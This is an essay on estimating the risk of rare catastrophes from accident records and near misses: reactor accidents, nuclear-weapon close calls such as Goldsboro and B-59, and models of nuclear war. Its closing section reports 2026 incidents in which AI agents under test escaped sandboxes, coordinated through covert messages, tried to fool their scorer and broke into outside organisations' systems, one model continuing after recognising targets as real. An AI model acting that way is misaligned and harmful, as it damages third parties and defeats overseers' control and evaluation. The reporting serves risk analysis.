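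The costliest accidents did not become less costly as the number of accidents fell. In an earlier version of the work, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), Wheatley and his colleagues found that the median cost after 1980 was less than a third of the earlier median, while extreme losses made up a larger share of the total. Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84% of all the damage in the 2016 data. Wheatley and his colleagues fitted a curve to the costs and extended it to estimate a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. For a fleet of 388 reactors, that is an annual probability of about 0.5% to 1.2%.

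This is probably the best of the three approaches for a country deciding how much insurance to require, because it uses far more data and includes the size of the loss. Its weakness is that two accidents largely determine the far end of the curve. It also leaves out new designs and improvements made after Fukushima. Sovacool responds in a University of Sussex news release that the risk remains as long as older plants keep running. Wheatley and colleagues address the objection that every accident changes the industry, leaving no stable series to analyse. They reply that insurers still find regular patterns in losses, even though people and companies learn from them too.

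### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war

The Soviet Union became the second nuclear-armed state in 1949, when it tested its first atomic bomb. No two nuclear-armed states fought a nuclear war with each other in the 77 years from then to 2026.

A record of 77 years without nuclear war can be used to set an upper bound on the annual risk. If the annual probability of a nuclear war is *p*, the chance of 77 years without one is (1 − p)⁷⁷, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.8%. Statisticians call 3.8% the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate the chance of such a record would be less than 1 in 20. The bound is not an estimate of the risk, which could be far lower. But the risk is not zero, even though dividing zero wars by 77 years gives that figure.

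The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule in the eighteenth century that does give an estimate. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After 77 years without nuclear war, Laplace's rule gives an annual probability of 1 in 79, or about 1.3%. The rule treats every annual probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any evidence is seen, so someone who used it in 1949 would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year. If that person had instead thought the annual probability equally likely to lie between 0.01% and 0.1%, 0.1% and 1%, 1% and 10%, or 10% and 100%, and had spread their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range, their estimate after the same 77 years would be about 0.3%.

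The years themselves do little to settle which starting point is better.

| Annual probability of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

The record of no nuclear war since 1949 is strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year. But it is only twice as likely at a risk of 0.1% a year as at 1%. Someone who thought those two rates equally likely in 1949 should now give 0.1% a probability of about two in three. The record would have to last about 330 years to be twenty times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. Yet a nuclear war within a child's lifetime is about seven times as likely at 1% as at 0.1%.

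These calculations also assume that the annual probability has not changed since 1949, although the number of nuclear-armed states has grown from two to nine, and their weapons, warning systems and relations have all changed. Hellman quotes President Kennedy's later estimate that the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. Suppose that the risk was one in three in 1962 and 0.5% in every other year. The chance of 77 years without a nuclear war would be

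2/3 × 0.995⁷⁶ ≈ 0.46

which is the same as for a steady 1% a year. Nobody could tell the two histories apart by counting quiet years, but they have different implications. If most of the danger came in one crisis, governments could reduce it greatly by preventing another. The 3.8% bound is therefore a bound on something like the average risk since 1949. The risk in 2027 could be well above it.

Scouras's other objection to treating nuclear attacks as a frequency is that the first attack and the reaction to it would greatly change the chance of a second. After Fukushima, the world still had more than 400 reactors, most of them largely unchanged, so statisticians could keep counting accidents as before. They would have little reason to expect the old rate of attacks to continue after a nuclear war.

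### The anthropic shadow

People can look back on 77 years without a nuclear war only if they are alive to do so. A disaster that leaves no observers will be missing from every observer's past, however common it is. In a 2010 article, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this kind of selection, which they called the "anthropic shadow", can make a catastrophe seem less likely than it is.

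The argument can be put in a formula. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened during some past period, and Q the chance that observers survive if it does. Among all the histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in them is

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If a catastrophe happens in half of all histories and observers survive it a tenth of the time, only about 9% of the histories with observers include a catastrophe, and the share falls to zero if observers never survive.

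Ćirković and his colleagues focused mainly on natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. The table applies their reasoning to nuclear war. It shows how often survivors would look back on 77 years without a nuclear war, for two rates of war.

| Chance that observers survive a nuclear war | Peaceful record if the risk is 0.1% a year | Peaceful record if the risk is 1% a year |
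|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93% | 46% |
| 50% | 96% | 63% |
| 10% | 99% | 90% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, survivors see a clean record whatever the risk, so on this argument the record is worthless as evidence.

One can accept this reasoning and still object that it matters little for nuclear war. Even a very large nuclear war would probably leave many people alive, and some of them would remember it. Nuclear war therefore falls near the top of the table, where the shadow is weak. The shadow would be stronger for a catastrophe that killed everyone.

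Other critics reject the reasoning itself. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, because he was far more likely to survive if they did. This is true even though he would not be there to wonder about it if they had hit him. Similarly, a person in 1949 was more likely to live to see 2026 if the risk of war was low.

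The disagreement is over whether to treat the existence of observers as already known. The table shows how likely observers are to see no war, given that they exist. The critics count their existence as part of the evidence, so the full observation is "there was no war, and people are here to say so". If people were certain to be here without a war, that observation is exactly as likely as no war. The chances are then 93% and 46% again, and the record favours the lower rate by two to one, whatever the value of Q.

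The critics seem to be right about anyone who could have stated both possibilities in advance and then lived through the period. The selection effect is a better reason for caution about the distant past, when there were no people to make predictions. Either way, the effect matters little for nuclear war, because two-to-one evidence is weak even without it.

### What a few years without an AI catastrophe show

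Large numbers of people have used general-purpose AI systems since late 2022, and in those roughly four years none of the systems has caused a catastrophe. With no events in four years, the 95% upper bound on the annual probability of a catastrophe is about 53%, and Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 6 chance for the next year. Neither figure is a sound estimate of the risk, because four years is too short a record to rule out even a high annual probability.

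Even that overstates what we can infer from the record about the next system. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, gives the average age of the world's 415 operating reactors as about 32 years. Most of the reactors that run next year will also have run this year, so their record is relevant. AI developers, by contrast, replace their leading systems every few months. A new system has no record of its own, and experience with its predecessor is useful only to the extent that the two systems are alike.

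The reason for expecting newer reactors to be safer also doesn't apply to AI systems. Reactor designers mostly tried to make the same kind of machine less likely to fail. AI developers improve their safeguards too, but they also make each system more capable, including of dangerous things. Suppose that the annual risk of an AI catastrophe was 0.1% in the first year and has doubled every year since. The chance of four years without a catastrophe would still be 98.5%. If the doubling continued, the chance of a catastrophe in the next four years would be about 22%. With a steady annual risk of 0.1%, the chance of four years without a catastrophe is 99.6%, so we can't use this record to distinguish a constant small risk from one that is growing fast.

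A low risk per use can still add up to a high risk per year, so measuring risk by the number of uses instead of years, as people often suggest, can mislead. The enormous number of times people have used AI systems without a catastrophe is some evidence of safety. But if they have used the systems a trillion times without one, the 95% upper bound is about three catastrophes per trillion uses. If people then use the systems another trillion times in a single year, the same bound allows for about three catastrophes that year.

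Uses of an AI model are not independent trials either, because copies of one model share its flaws. If a flaw appears only in conditions that have not yet arisen, a trillion ordinary uses will not reveal it, just as years of routine generator tests could not show what a tsunami would do to the generators.

Wide use is good evidence for some narrower claims. It shows that ordinary users' work with current systems does not often turn the systems' ordinary mistakes into disasters. It also suggests that people who want to cause mass harm have not found it easy to do so with the systems and safeguards available so far. And it counts against predictions of an almost immediate catastrophe. If the risk had been 50% a year from 2022, the chance of getting through the next four years without a catastrophe would have been only about 6%.

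Four quiet years of AI use count for very little against the view that the danger will begin only when AI systems can carry out long plans and escape the people controlling them. On that view, earlier systems would not have posed this danger, so quiet years are what one would expect. To test the view, an analyst would need to know how close current systems are to those abilities, which a count of years or users can't show.

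The AI record is so short that the anthropic shadow hardly matters, even though some of the feared AI catastrophes would be more likely than nuclear war to leave no survivors. Four years without a catastrophe are only about 4% more likely if the annual risk is 0.1% than if it is 1%. Smaller accidents are more informative, as they were for Wheatley and colleagues, because they are more frequent and leave people alive to study them.

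## Near misses with nuclear weapons

Hellman explains why near misses matter by comparing each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war. Every toss so far has landed on tails. The coin is probably weighted toward tails if it drops straight onto that side every time, but if it sometimes teeters on its edge first, heads is more likely than the run of tails suggests. To use near misses as evidence, an analyst has to know how far each event went and what stopped it, and people often disagree about both.

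### Two hydrogen bombs at Goldsboro

Around midnight on 23–24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. The bomber was on airborne alert, a programme that kept nuclear-armed aircraft flying around the clock in case of a surprise Soviet attack. Three of the crew died, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*, one of these bombs would have been 260 times as powerful as those dropped on Japan.

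In 1958 an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion with weapons of this type, which had their nuclear material permanently sealed inside, was extremely remote and, with proper safety controls, "approaches zero". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes the briefing and an analysis of the Goldsboro crash that engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote a few weeks after it.

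Both bombs were in the "safe" position when they fell. As the aircraft broke up, it pulled out pins that a person would normally have to remove, and both bombs began their arming sequence. One came down under its parachute and landed almost intact. Its arming switch was still on "safe", which prevented a nuclear explosion. The other fell freely, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts that the bomb needed to explode.

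The engineers' description of the damage is not seriously disputed, but people disagree about how close the accident came to causing a nuclear explosion. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said a few years later that the country had avoided one "by the slightest margin of chance". According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2013), Parker Jones, a Sandia scientist who reviewed the accident in 1969, found that three of the four safety devices on one bomb had failed. But the fourth device worked as intended and prevented an explosion.

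The margin of safety depends on how reliable that switch was in a crash. The people of Goldsboro were fairly safe if it failed in 1 crash out of 1,000, but lucky if it failed in 1 out of 5. The bomb that fell freely is evidence for the higher failure rate, because the crash turned the same kind of switch to "armed". Switches of this kind had also failed in other incidents.

### The submarine B-59

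In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines toward Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships tracked one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. The Americans did not know about the nuclear torpedo. Their ships' logs record the pursuit and the surfacing, but what happened among the Soviet officers is much less certain.

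The best-known version comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team. Hellman retells it in a Stanford University course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. In Orlov's account, the submarine was still underwater, out of radio contact and extremely hot. Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might have begun and wanted to use the nuclear torpedo, but others on board calmed him down.

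Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different version in a 2012 interview that the National Security Archive describes. B-59 had already surfaced to charge its batteries when American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their guns. Savitsky thought he was under attack and ordered the crew to dive urgently and prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking and called him back. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

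Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public talk about the incident, in 1997, he avoided saying whether Savitsky had ordered the use of a nuclear weapon. He said only that a captain in that position could have dived, believed he was at war and acted accordingly. The commanders' report, drafted in December 1962, omits the incident. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) also cites an account in which Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky but the submarine was never close to launching the torpedo.

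Hellman suggests that a probability of around 25% that the torpedo would be used would not be unreasonable, since one of the two officers wanted to use it. That estimate depends on Orlov's version of events. If Ketov was right, Savitsky still had to get below, pass on the order and keep to it while the crew prepared the weapon, and Arkhipov could have objected at any point. Someone who believes Ketov could reasonably put the chance at a few percent, and someone who accepts the mildest account could put it far below 1%.

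### The false alarm of June 1980

Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then more. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning system, checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. The false alarm happened again three days later.

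Investigators traced the false alarm to a cheap computer chip. NORAD tested its links to other command posts by constantly sending them messages that reported zero missiles, and the faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The Senate investigated, so the technical cause is better documented than the causes of most near misses.

How far up the alarm went is less certain. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, once received a call at night reporting a Soviet attack with 2,200 missiles. He was about to telephone the president when another call cancelled the warning. Writers disagree about whether this happened in June 1980 or in November 1979, when data from a training exercise appeared on the live warning screens.

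The duty officers had good reasons to doubt the alarm of 3 June. The numbers on the screens kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors had detected nothing. Relations with the Soviet Union were poor, but the two countries were not in a crisis like that of 1962. Officers who were already expecting an attack might have been slower to dismiss the warning.

### Hellman's chain of 2008

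Analysts can estimate the annual probability of nuclear war by multiplying the number of near misses per year by the chance that one leads to war. They can count near misses, but they have to use judgment to estimate the chance of war, because no near miss has ever led to nuclear war.

In 2008 Hellman applied this approach to one route to war, a crisis over Cuba. He broke it into four steps.

| Step | Hellman's estimate | Annual probability of getting this far |
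|---|---|---|
| An event occurs that could cause a crisis | 3 events in 50 years | 6% |
| It leads to a major crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | 0.2% to 1% |
| A full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.5% |

Hellman's three events were the deployment of American missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Historians could dispute this list, but that would not change the result. If Hellman had found ten events in 50 years, 1 in 10 of them would have led to a major crisis, which still gives one crisis in 50 years.

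One crisis in 50 years is too little data to estimate the annual rate precisely, because it is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%.

There is no direct evidence for the third step, so Hellman used the opinions of people who took part in the decisions during the 1962 crisis. Their estimates of the odds of war ranged from President Kennedy's, which was high, down to about 1%, from his adviser McGeorge Bundy. Hellman set Bundy's figure aside because Kennedy's advisers hadn't known about the nuclear torpedoes and had given little thought to the possibility that Soviet troops in Cuba had nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. These are good reasons to raise Bundy's estimate, but not necessarily to 10%. With Bundy's 1%, the chain gives a risk of between 0.002% and 0.01% a year.

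Hellman called his range a lower bound because he had left out every cause of nuclear war except a Cuban crisis. The range is a lower bound only if his estimates for the last two steps aren't too high. His later writing puts the low end of his estimate for the third step at 1%, but *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), a report on the work at the time, puts it at 10%. His published result requires the 10% figure.

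### Why his estimate rose to 1%

Hellman's current estimate of about 1% a year is twice the top of his 2008 range. The increase comes from changes in his method, not from events that doubled the danger. He now estimates the risk from all causes instead of only crises like the Cuban missile crisis, and he no longer chooses low figures to avoid seeming alarmist.

In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) still recommends breaking the problem into steps to find ways of reducing the risk, but for a first estimate he now prefers to ask only which power of ten is most plausible. He chooses 1% a year, between the limits of 0.1% and 10% discussed earlier. Over ten years he presented those limits to about 1,000 people, and the vast majority agreed with both. Their agreement is weak support because he had suggested the figures.

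Near misses mainly affect the lower limit of the risk estimate. Hellman counts one major crisis in 66 years, so the risk from such crises depends on how likely one is to end in nuclear war.

| Chance that a crisis like 1962 ends in nuclear war | Resulting annual probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015% |
| 10% | 0.15% |
| 33% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.76% |

Even if every such crisis had a 50% chance of causing nuclear war, the annual risk from them would be below 1%. Reaching Hellman's figure therefore requires either some rounding or a substantial risk from smaller crises, accidents and false alarms. If Bundy is right about 1962, nearly all the risk would have to come from those other causes.

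Hellman no longer thinks the risk is steady. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compares it to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and once a year during the war. With a six-chamber gun, that is about 1.1% a year before the invasion and 17% a year during the war. At 17% a year, the chance of no nuclear use in three years would be about 58%, so three years without it would do little to show whether he was right.

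### A model of war by false alarm

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) examines a different route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches missiles in what its leaders believe is retaliation.

The American warning system had three levels of response. When one type of sensor indicated an attack, officers held a Missile Display Conference to investigate. If a second type of sensor seemed to confirm it, they held a Threat Assessment Conference. If they had high confidence in the warning, they called a Missile Attack Conference, at which the president would decide whether to launch. The president might have half an hour or almost no time, depending on where the missiles seemed to come from.

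Public figures cover 1977 to 1983, when NORAD held 999 display conferences, between 43 and 255 a year. It held two threat conferences in each of three of those years and none in the other four. There is no publicly known attack conference in the United States. The nearest Russian equivalent was in 1995, when the warning system wrongly flagged a Norwegian research rocket as a possible submarine-launched missile, and Russia's leaders decided not to respond.

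Barrett and his colleagues put these numbers into a fault tree with a mistaken launch at the top. An OR gate below it joins a launch in calm times and a launch during a crisis. In calm times, a mistaken launch happens only if a false alarm is serious enough for a threat conference, officers promote it to an attack conference, and leaders decide to launch. In a crisis, less evidence is enough, so an alarm from a single type of sensor also counts if officers can't explain it in time. The model also includes a terrorist nuclear explosion that one country mistakes for an attack by the other, but this adds little to the risk.

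They ran the model under two assumptions. In "Danger Calm", leaders might believe a false alarm at any time. In "Safe Calm", leaders would never launch in response to one outside a crisis. Since most of the inputs were uncertain, they ran 10,000 simulations, each with different values.

| Annual probability of a mistaken launch | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
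| Range covering 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the range is 350 times the bottom under Danger Calm and 5,000 times the bottom under Safe Calm. The means are higher than the medians because a minority of simulations gave very high risks. Under Danger Calm, about half the risk comes from crises, although the model assumes they take up less than 0.2% of the time, so a day of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day.

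The weakest input is the chance that leaders would launch. Barrett and his colleagues knew of only one attack conference, in 1995, and it did not lead to a launch. Their method works much like Laplace's rule, which gives a 1 in 3 chance of a launch next time after one case without a launch. The 1 in 3 figure is high because there is only one case. It contains no information about how leaders behave. Barrett and his colleagues acknowledge that the problem with their approach is most obvious here, and ask readers to focus more on the ranges and trends than on any single number.

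Their Danger Calm median is close to Hellman's 1%, but the agreement is weak evidence that either estimate is right. His estimate covers nuclear war from every cause, while theirs covers only war caused by false alarms. They also took their rate of crises from his 2008 work, so the two estimates share one of their most doubtful inputs.

The model is more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm. The median would then fall from 0.9% to 0.3% under Danger Calm and from 0.3% to 0.03% under Safe Calm. One country acting alone would get about half or more of that benefit. These comparisons could still be wrong, but a mistake that affects every result equally would distort them less.

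### Sixty incidents and no total

Carl Lundgren (2013) estimated the past risk of nuclear war instead of the risk next year. He considered three routes to nuclear war: a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates. He concluded that the chance of a nuclear war during the first 66 years of the nuclear age had been more than 50%, or a little over 1% a year if spread evenly.

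Baum and colleagues tried to cover every way a nuclear war could begin. They described 14 scenarios and collected 60 historical incidents, which they think may be the largest such list. One incident is the Second World War, the only actual nuclear war, and the other 59 are near misses or possible near misses. They declined to calculate a total probability because they would have needed to estimate how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about that.

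The table shows how much depends on the missing judgment. It assumes that the 59 incidents happened over 73 years and that each had the same chance of leading to nuclear war.

| Average chance that an incident led to war | Annual probability of nuclear war | Chance of no war in all 59 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.008% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 94% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 55% |
| 5% | 4% | 5% |

The absence of war is fairly strong evidence against an average of 5% or more, but it is weak evidence for choosing among the other rows. Baum and his colleagues were right not to give a total if they could only have done so by picking a row.

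The list is also incomplete. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, points out that any public list of close calls will remain biased, because governments keep many incidents secret. He thinks a fuller list could still help establish a lower bound on the risk. That would also require a minimum value for how close the known incidents came.

Adding incidents does surprisingly little by itself. Suppose there were *n* near misses in *T* years, and the last safeguard held every time. Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 ÷ (n + 2) that it fails next time, so the annual risk is

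(n ÷ T) × 1 ÷ (n + 2)

With one near miss in 77 years, the rule gives an annual risk of 0.4%. With ten it gives 1.1%, and with 59 it gives 1.3%. It also gives 1.3% if we ignore near misses and count only the years without nuclear war. Each new near miss is evidence that danger arises more often, but also that the last safeguard works, and the two effects nearly cancel. For the same reason, lowering the rate of false alarms in the model by Barrett and his colleagues doesn't reduce the risk of war in proportion. To improve on these estimates, an analyst has to find out why each incident stopped short of war.

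### Luck or working safeguards

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that near misses show how fragile nuclear organisations are. In a complicated system, small failures can combine in ways nobody planned for, and extra safety devices can add new ways to fail. Officers also have reasons to hide mistakes, so their organisations learn less than they should.

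One of Sagan's examples comes from the same day as the B-59 incident. An American U-2 spy plane got lost over the Arctic and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear missiles. He observed that the only remaining control over these weapons was "the discipline of the individual pilots". The Soviet fighters never reached the U-2 or its escorts.

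Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, reviewed many of the same cases in 2017 and concluded that no incident since 1945 had come close to nuclear war. He thinks procedures mostly worked and leaders became more careful as the danger grew. On this view, a false alarm that officers recognise as false is evidence that the checks are good. Patricia Lewis and her colleagues at Chatham House, a British research institute, had argued in 2014 that many incidents came very close.

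The two sides can agree on every fact of an incident and still disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Tertrais's reading is stronger if a safeguard stopped the incident as its designers intended and also works in tests and in other incidents. Sagan's is stronger if the incident stopped because of something nobody planned, such as an officer blocking a stairway. The number of safeguards left also matters, because a false alarm caught by the first of five independent checks is much less worrying than one caught by the last.

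By these standards, the false alarm of June 1980 supports Tertrais's view fairly well, at least for calm times, because officers checked the sensors as they were supposed to. But the same fault returned three days later, which is some evidence against his view. Goldsboro fits Sagan's view better, because only one switch kept the bomb that landed by parachute from detonating, and the crash moved the same kind of switch in the other bomb. The B-59 incident could support either view, depending on which witness is right.

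Counts at each level of alarm would also help. About 1 in 170 of NORAD's display conferences from 1977 to 1983 led to a threat conference. If the same fraction of alarms passed each later stage, the United States would have an attack conference about once every 200 years and a mistaken launch about once every 30,000. This calculation, the most encouraging the data allow, assumes that the later checks are as good as the earlier one and don't fail for the same reasons. That assumption fails in a crisis, because the warning system requires less evidence just when leaders are most ready to believe it.

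### How people respond to a near miss

In one experiment, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to judge a manager whose decisions about a space mission led to success, failure or a near miss. Only the outcome differed, but participants rated the manager who avoided failure by luck about as highly as the one who succeeded, and well above the one who failed.

In other experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who learned of earlier near misses chose the riskier one more often than those who didn't. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily concluded that failure was less likely.

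Later work by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and fewer when they saw it as one that almost happened. Sagan and Tertrais are in effect arguing over which description to use, so their disagreement could affect how much governments spend on safety.

In the 1970s, American officials behaved much like the participants. A review at Sandia had found that engineers could not predict how likely some weapons were to explode in certain accidents, or show how unsafe a given weapon was. One possible response was to replace the whole stockpile. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvements were acceptable because no accidental nuclear explosion had occurred. Sandia's experts found this disturbing and later identified four types of weapon that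 needed urgent attention.

### How reactor regulators score near misses

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how close each reactor incident came to an accident. It began in 1979, after the Lewis review recommended this kind of analysis. Analysts take the incident as given and use the plant's fault trees and event trees to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the core been damaged. They call the incident a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

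Suppose, for example, that the two-pump plant described earlier needs emergency cooling, and one pump fails to start but the other works. If pump failures are independent, the conditional probability of an accident is 1 in 100. If a tenth of failures have a cause that disables both pumps, it is about 11 in 100. The incident looks the same to the operators in both cases, but it is about eleven times as serious in the second.

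Analysts can use scores like these to rank incidents, look for trends and compare plants. The scores are only as good as the fault trees behind them, and an analyst may still overlook a cause shared by several failures. But critics can check the assumptions behind a particular incident's score, which they can't do with a general statement that the world came close to war.

There is no public system for reporting near misses with nuclear weapons. Much of the information is secret, partly because an adversary could use a list of weak points. Barrett and colleagues report that NORAD has not released its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so their model had to use figures about thirty years old. Secrecy also exists within governments. When a Sandia physicist surveyed weapon safety in 1959, he had to collect accident data from reluctant armed services, and he recommended a regular channel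 for reporting every accident to the Atomic Energy Commission.

Even if governments published all their records of nuclear near misses, analysts could not estimate the risk of nuclear war as well as they estimate the risk of a reactor accident. Reactor analysts can start from a detailed model of each plant, but the later steps toward nuclear war are decisions by a few people under conditions that have rarely or never occurred. A government could still publish part of what the reactor regulator does, such as yearly counts of alarms at each level. These would show whether the warning system was getting better or worse, and would reveal little about how its sensors work.

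### Near misses that changed policy

The Goldsboro crash led to technical changes before any change in policy. Engineers found that cords on the bombs had pulled out safety pins as the aircraft broke up, and urged the Air Force to speed up a programme to remove the cords. But bombers continued to fly on airborne alert. Another B-52 carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in January 1966 after colliding with a tanker aircraft, and a third crashed in Greenland in January 1968. The Pentagon ended the flights only then, seven years after Goldsboro, as Arms Control Wonk recounts. The crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered radioactive material abroad, and the United States had to clean it up and deal with the diplomatic consequences.

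A safety review in the late 1960s also set a target of no more than a 1 in a million annual risk of an accidental nuclear explosion for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. The review at Sandia in the 1970s found that engineers could not show how some weapons would behave in an accident, so they could not tell whether the arsenal met the target.

After the alarms of 1979 and 1980, NORAD built a separate facility for testing its software and changed the messages it sent to other command posts so that those posts could detect such errors. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The incident on B-59 led to no such changes at the time, because the Americans did not know about it and the Soviet commanders kept it secret for almost forty years.

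## AI incidents of 2026 as near misses

Between April and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computers of at least five outside organisations. Nobody is known to have been hurt. The agents left detailed records, so analysts can often see how far an incident went, which is rarely possible for nuclear near misses.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. To see their full ability, it switched off some of their usual safeguards and relied on a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet. OpenAI's August technical report described how agents got out through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. The agents found login credentials that people had left exposed online and used them from 11 to 13 July to break into Hugging Face, a company that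 hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They went from a foothold in one part of the system to administrator-level access in several in less than 13 hours. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of this, and the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

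At OpenAI's offices, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

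Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built such a check. The researchers think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

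Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about other activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to investigate, and a day later they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was to blame when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

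OpenAI could have acted earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to a test run, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. They took the service offline and closed the flaws they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to exchange messages.

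After the intrusion, OpenAI withdrew the test, removed the software service from its research environment and imposed stricter isolation and network limits. It also stopped training and running the research model. Its longer-term plans include monitoring agents' written reasoning and centralizing incident response.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left the internet open.

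The most serious harm came from Claude Opus 4.7, which took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

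Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this rate doesn't show how often a model would attack a real target it came across, because most of the other runs may never have touched a real system.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). That description fits the runs in which the model mistook real systems for simulated ones. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because in all four of its runs the model recognised that the target was real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then dismissed the idea. Only the research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

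Anthropic halted its cyber tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and promised to monitor test records continuously and check contractors more closely. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that the company temporarily halted some training and made organisational changes.

### The Medicare portal

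On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine in an internal test broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, the agent saw non-public aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

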